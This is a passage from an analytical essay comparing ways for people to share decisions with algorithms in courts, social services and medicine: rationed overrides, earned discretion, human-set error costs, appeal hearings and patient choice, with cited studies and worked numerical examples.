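The two people judge independently of the AI, so they don't double-count evidence the AI also uses. Amin and colleagues found that withholding a weak AI's forecast can be the best policy for this reason. But neither person can reverse the machine's decision alone. The affected person is assured only that at least one human reached the same decision without the machine's influence.

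### Rationing overrides

A court or agency could instead let each official override the algorithm only a limited number of times. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models how a caseworker should use those overrides. Suppose she has two households left to place and one override. Half the time the standard rule is already right and an override gains nothing. Otherwise it gains 10 units on average. Saving the override for the second household therefore gains 5 units on average, so she should use it on the first only if the gain there is above 5. She should wait longer when the gains are more concentrated in rare emergencies.

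In the model, she can see how much each override would gain. If she can't, a limit on overrides still caps the loss of accuracy. In the invented example, a person overrode a 90-percent-accurate algorithm in 120 of 1,000 cases and was right in a third of them, so accuracy fell to 86 percent. If she had been limited to 40 overrides and still been right in a third of them, accuracy would have fallen only to 88.7 percent. If she had used all 40 on her well-founded exceptions, of which 32 were right and 8 wrong, it would have risen to 92.4 percent.

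Evidence that officials would choose well is lacking. Pokharel and colleagues examined records from 2008 to 2014 in St. Louis, where caseworkers placed homeless households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. They inferred the usual rule from past placements and counted departures from it. When the rule favoured transitional housing, the odds that caseworkers sent a household to a shelter instead were 19 percent lower for a typical rise in recent openings. Departures were also more common on Mondays than on other weekdays, though a backlog of difficult weekend cases could explain that. The study did not measure whether departures helped anyone, and caseworkers had no formal limit on how many they could make.

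Limiting overrides would be unfair in a court, because a defendant with a strong case for release might appear after the judge had used her last one. A limit is also most restrictive when the algorithm fails and many overrides are justified, so the institution would need a way to suspend the limit.

### Earning the right to overrule

Letting only people with good records override the algorithm could lower the cost of keeping people in charge, because skill varies so much. If the algorithm had decided the weaker judges' bail cases in the mid-Atlantic city, the court would have done slightly better than the algorithm alone, instead of 2.4 points worse. The real gain would probably be smaller, since some judges with good records may have been lucky.

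In the tie-break data, skilled people also seem most useful in disputed cases. With a strong performer as the tie-breaker, the method beat AI advice by 17 points when the first person was weak and 5.6 points when the first person was strong. With a weak tie-breaker, it did about 1 to 3 points worse than AI advice. A hospital could therefore reserve its senior doctors for disputed cases.

In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues predicted little benefit from adjusting the split to each participant's skill. They had already chosen the cutoffs that worked best for the average participant, and moving a good cutoff slightly changes few results.

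Overall accuracy is also a poor test for granting discretion. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that a rule based only on the overall accuracy of the person and the AI generally can't outperform both. A buyer might deserve authority over new products but not old ones, so the company has to record where her overrides succeed.

Such a record takes time to build, because someone whose overrides are right 60 percent of the time needs about 100 of them before her record is clearly better than chance. In bail courts the record is also incomplete, because a judge's mistaken releases become known but her needless detentions do not. A court that counted only the known mistakes would reward judges for overriding the algorithm to jail defendants. It could avoid this by comparing judges who are randomly assigned similar cases, but a small court may have too few judges.

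### Letting people set the aims

People can also decide how serious each kind of error is and leave the individual cases to the algorithm. A legislature that counts a needless jailing as a third as bad as a missed offender has in effect chosen to jail anyone whose risk is above 25 percent, and one that counts the two as equally bad has chosen a cutoff of 50 percent. The algorithm applies that choice to everyone, which removes both the differences between harsh and lenient judges and the judges' lapses.

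*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to systems that sometimes call in a person. Its model learns from past cases how people respond to different ways of presenting an AI's advice. A planner enters the cost of each kind of error and of a person's time, and the system chooses when to consult someone and what to show them. If specialists become busier, the planner can raise the cost of their time without retraining the model. The method matched or outperformed the alternatives in three tests, but one test used simulated human responses.

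Whoever sets the system's aims gains a great deal of power over the people who use it. In the fact-checking study, showing people the AI's exact probability was best for accuracy, but a simple recommendation would have been best for getting them to follow the AI. A manager who wanted compliance could therefore get it while formally leaving the decision to the people using the system.

A bad choice also affects every case. The Wisconsin bail formula did worse than the judge partly because the county had chosen a strict cutoff. A public body noticed and corrected such a flaw in the liver allocation score, but that formula was public, and many commercial systems are not. This design gives the public more control but leaves the official at the hearing with almost none.

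### A human hearing on appeal

An algorithm can decide first, and a person can then hear anyone who objects. In the invented court of 1,000 defendants, the algorithm jails 280 people, of whom 160 would not have offended and 120 would have. If half of each group appeals, the judge holds 140 hearings instead of 1,000, 80 of them for people who would not have offended.

If the judge releases 70 percent of the 80 harmless appellants and 30 percent of the 60 others, she frees 56 people who should be free and 18 who will offend. If a needless jailing counts as half as bad as a missed offender, the loss falls by 10 (56 × 0.5 − 18). If she can't tell the two groups apart and releases half of each, the loss rises by 10. A hearing therefore reduces the loss only if the defendant can tell her something useful, such as that the algorithm used someone else's record.

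Appeals correct only errors that go against the person concerned. Nobody appeals a mistaken release, and patients don't contest an insurer's approval of unnecessary treatment. This suits a rule meant to protect individuals from the state or a company, but appeals protect only people who manage to file them. Michigan's unemployment system treated a failure to respond as grounds for finding fraud, and Robodebt required people to produce old payslips. Automatic hearings for severe penalties would protect people who don't respond.

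The judge may also defer to the decision she is reviewing. Hiding the algorithm's score would not help much, because she would know that the algorithm had ruled against everyone who appeals. A court could mix in some cases that the algorithm decided in the defendant's favor, but this would require extra hearings. Even if the judge defers, the defendant gains the power to demand a person's attention and an explanation, which a signature on every decision does not guarantee.

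### Letting people choose who decides

Patients could choose for themselves between a human reader and an algorithm. In the invented screening programme, requiring a human reader for all 10,000 people cost $399,500. If a fifth of them chose a human reader, the cost would be about $80,000, and only they would take on the extra risk of a missed illness.

The choice has to be informed. People in the forecasting experiments often turned against a better algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, so a patient who has read about one failure may overestimate the danger. The programme could tell each patient the error rates of both options, but those rates will change as the software changes. If few people choose a human, the remaining readers may lose practice, or the hospital may let their waiting list grow until choosing a human is no longer practical.

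Letting people choose who decides works less well when mistakes harm others. Defendants with poor scores would choose the judge, and some would commit crimes that the algorithm's decision would have prevented. Making defendants choose before they see their scores would reduce this problem, though those with long records could guess them. A court could offer the choice only in cases where a mistaken release would do little harm.

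### Matching the rule to its purpose

If the purpose is to catch errors, splitting the cases is the most promising default, provided staff also check a random sample of the automated ones. The tie-break works better where people are nearly as accurate as the machine and make different mistakes, since two human opinions add little otherwise. Earned discretion fits jobs with frequent, visible results, such as ordering stock for a shop. Rationing is a fallback for institutions that can't tell good overrides from bad ones.

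Those rules leave authority mainly with professionals, and they leave less of it as the software improves. A rule meant to preserve agency therefore shouldn't copy them just because they lose less accuracy. A guarantee that a professional will sign off is worth less to a patient than choosing who or what decides, less to someone denied a benefit than an appeal, and less to the public than control over aims and cutoffs.

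These rules don't preserve the power to refuse an unlawful order. An official who hears only appeals or uncertain cases can't block the decisions the algorithm is confident about, and a legislature that controls the cutoffs may itself have given the order. A strict rule that people must decide is a better fit where that power matters. Limiting the rule to acts of force, such as arrest and detention, would sacrifice far less of the algorithms' gains than applying it everywhere. Officials would still need the time, evidence and job security to refuse.
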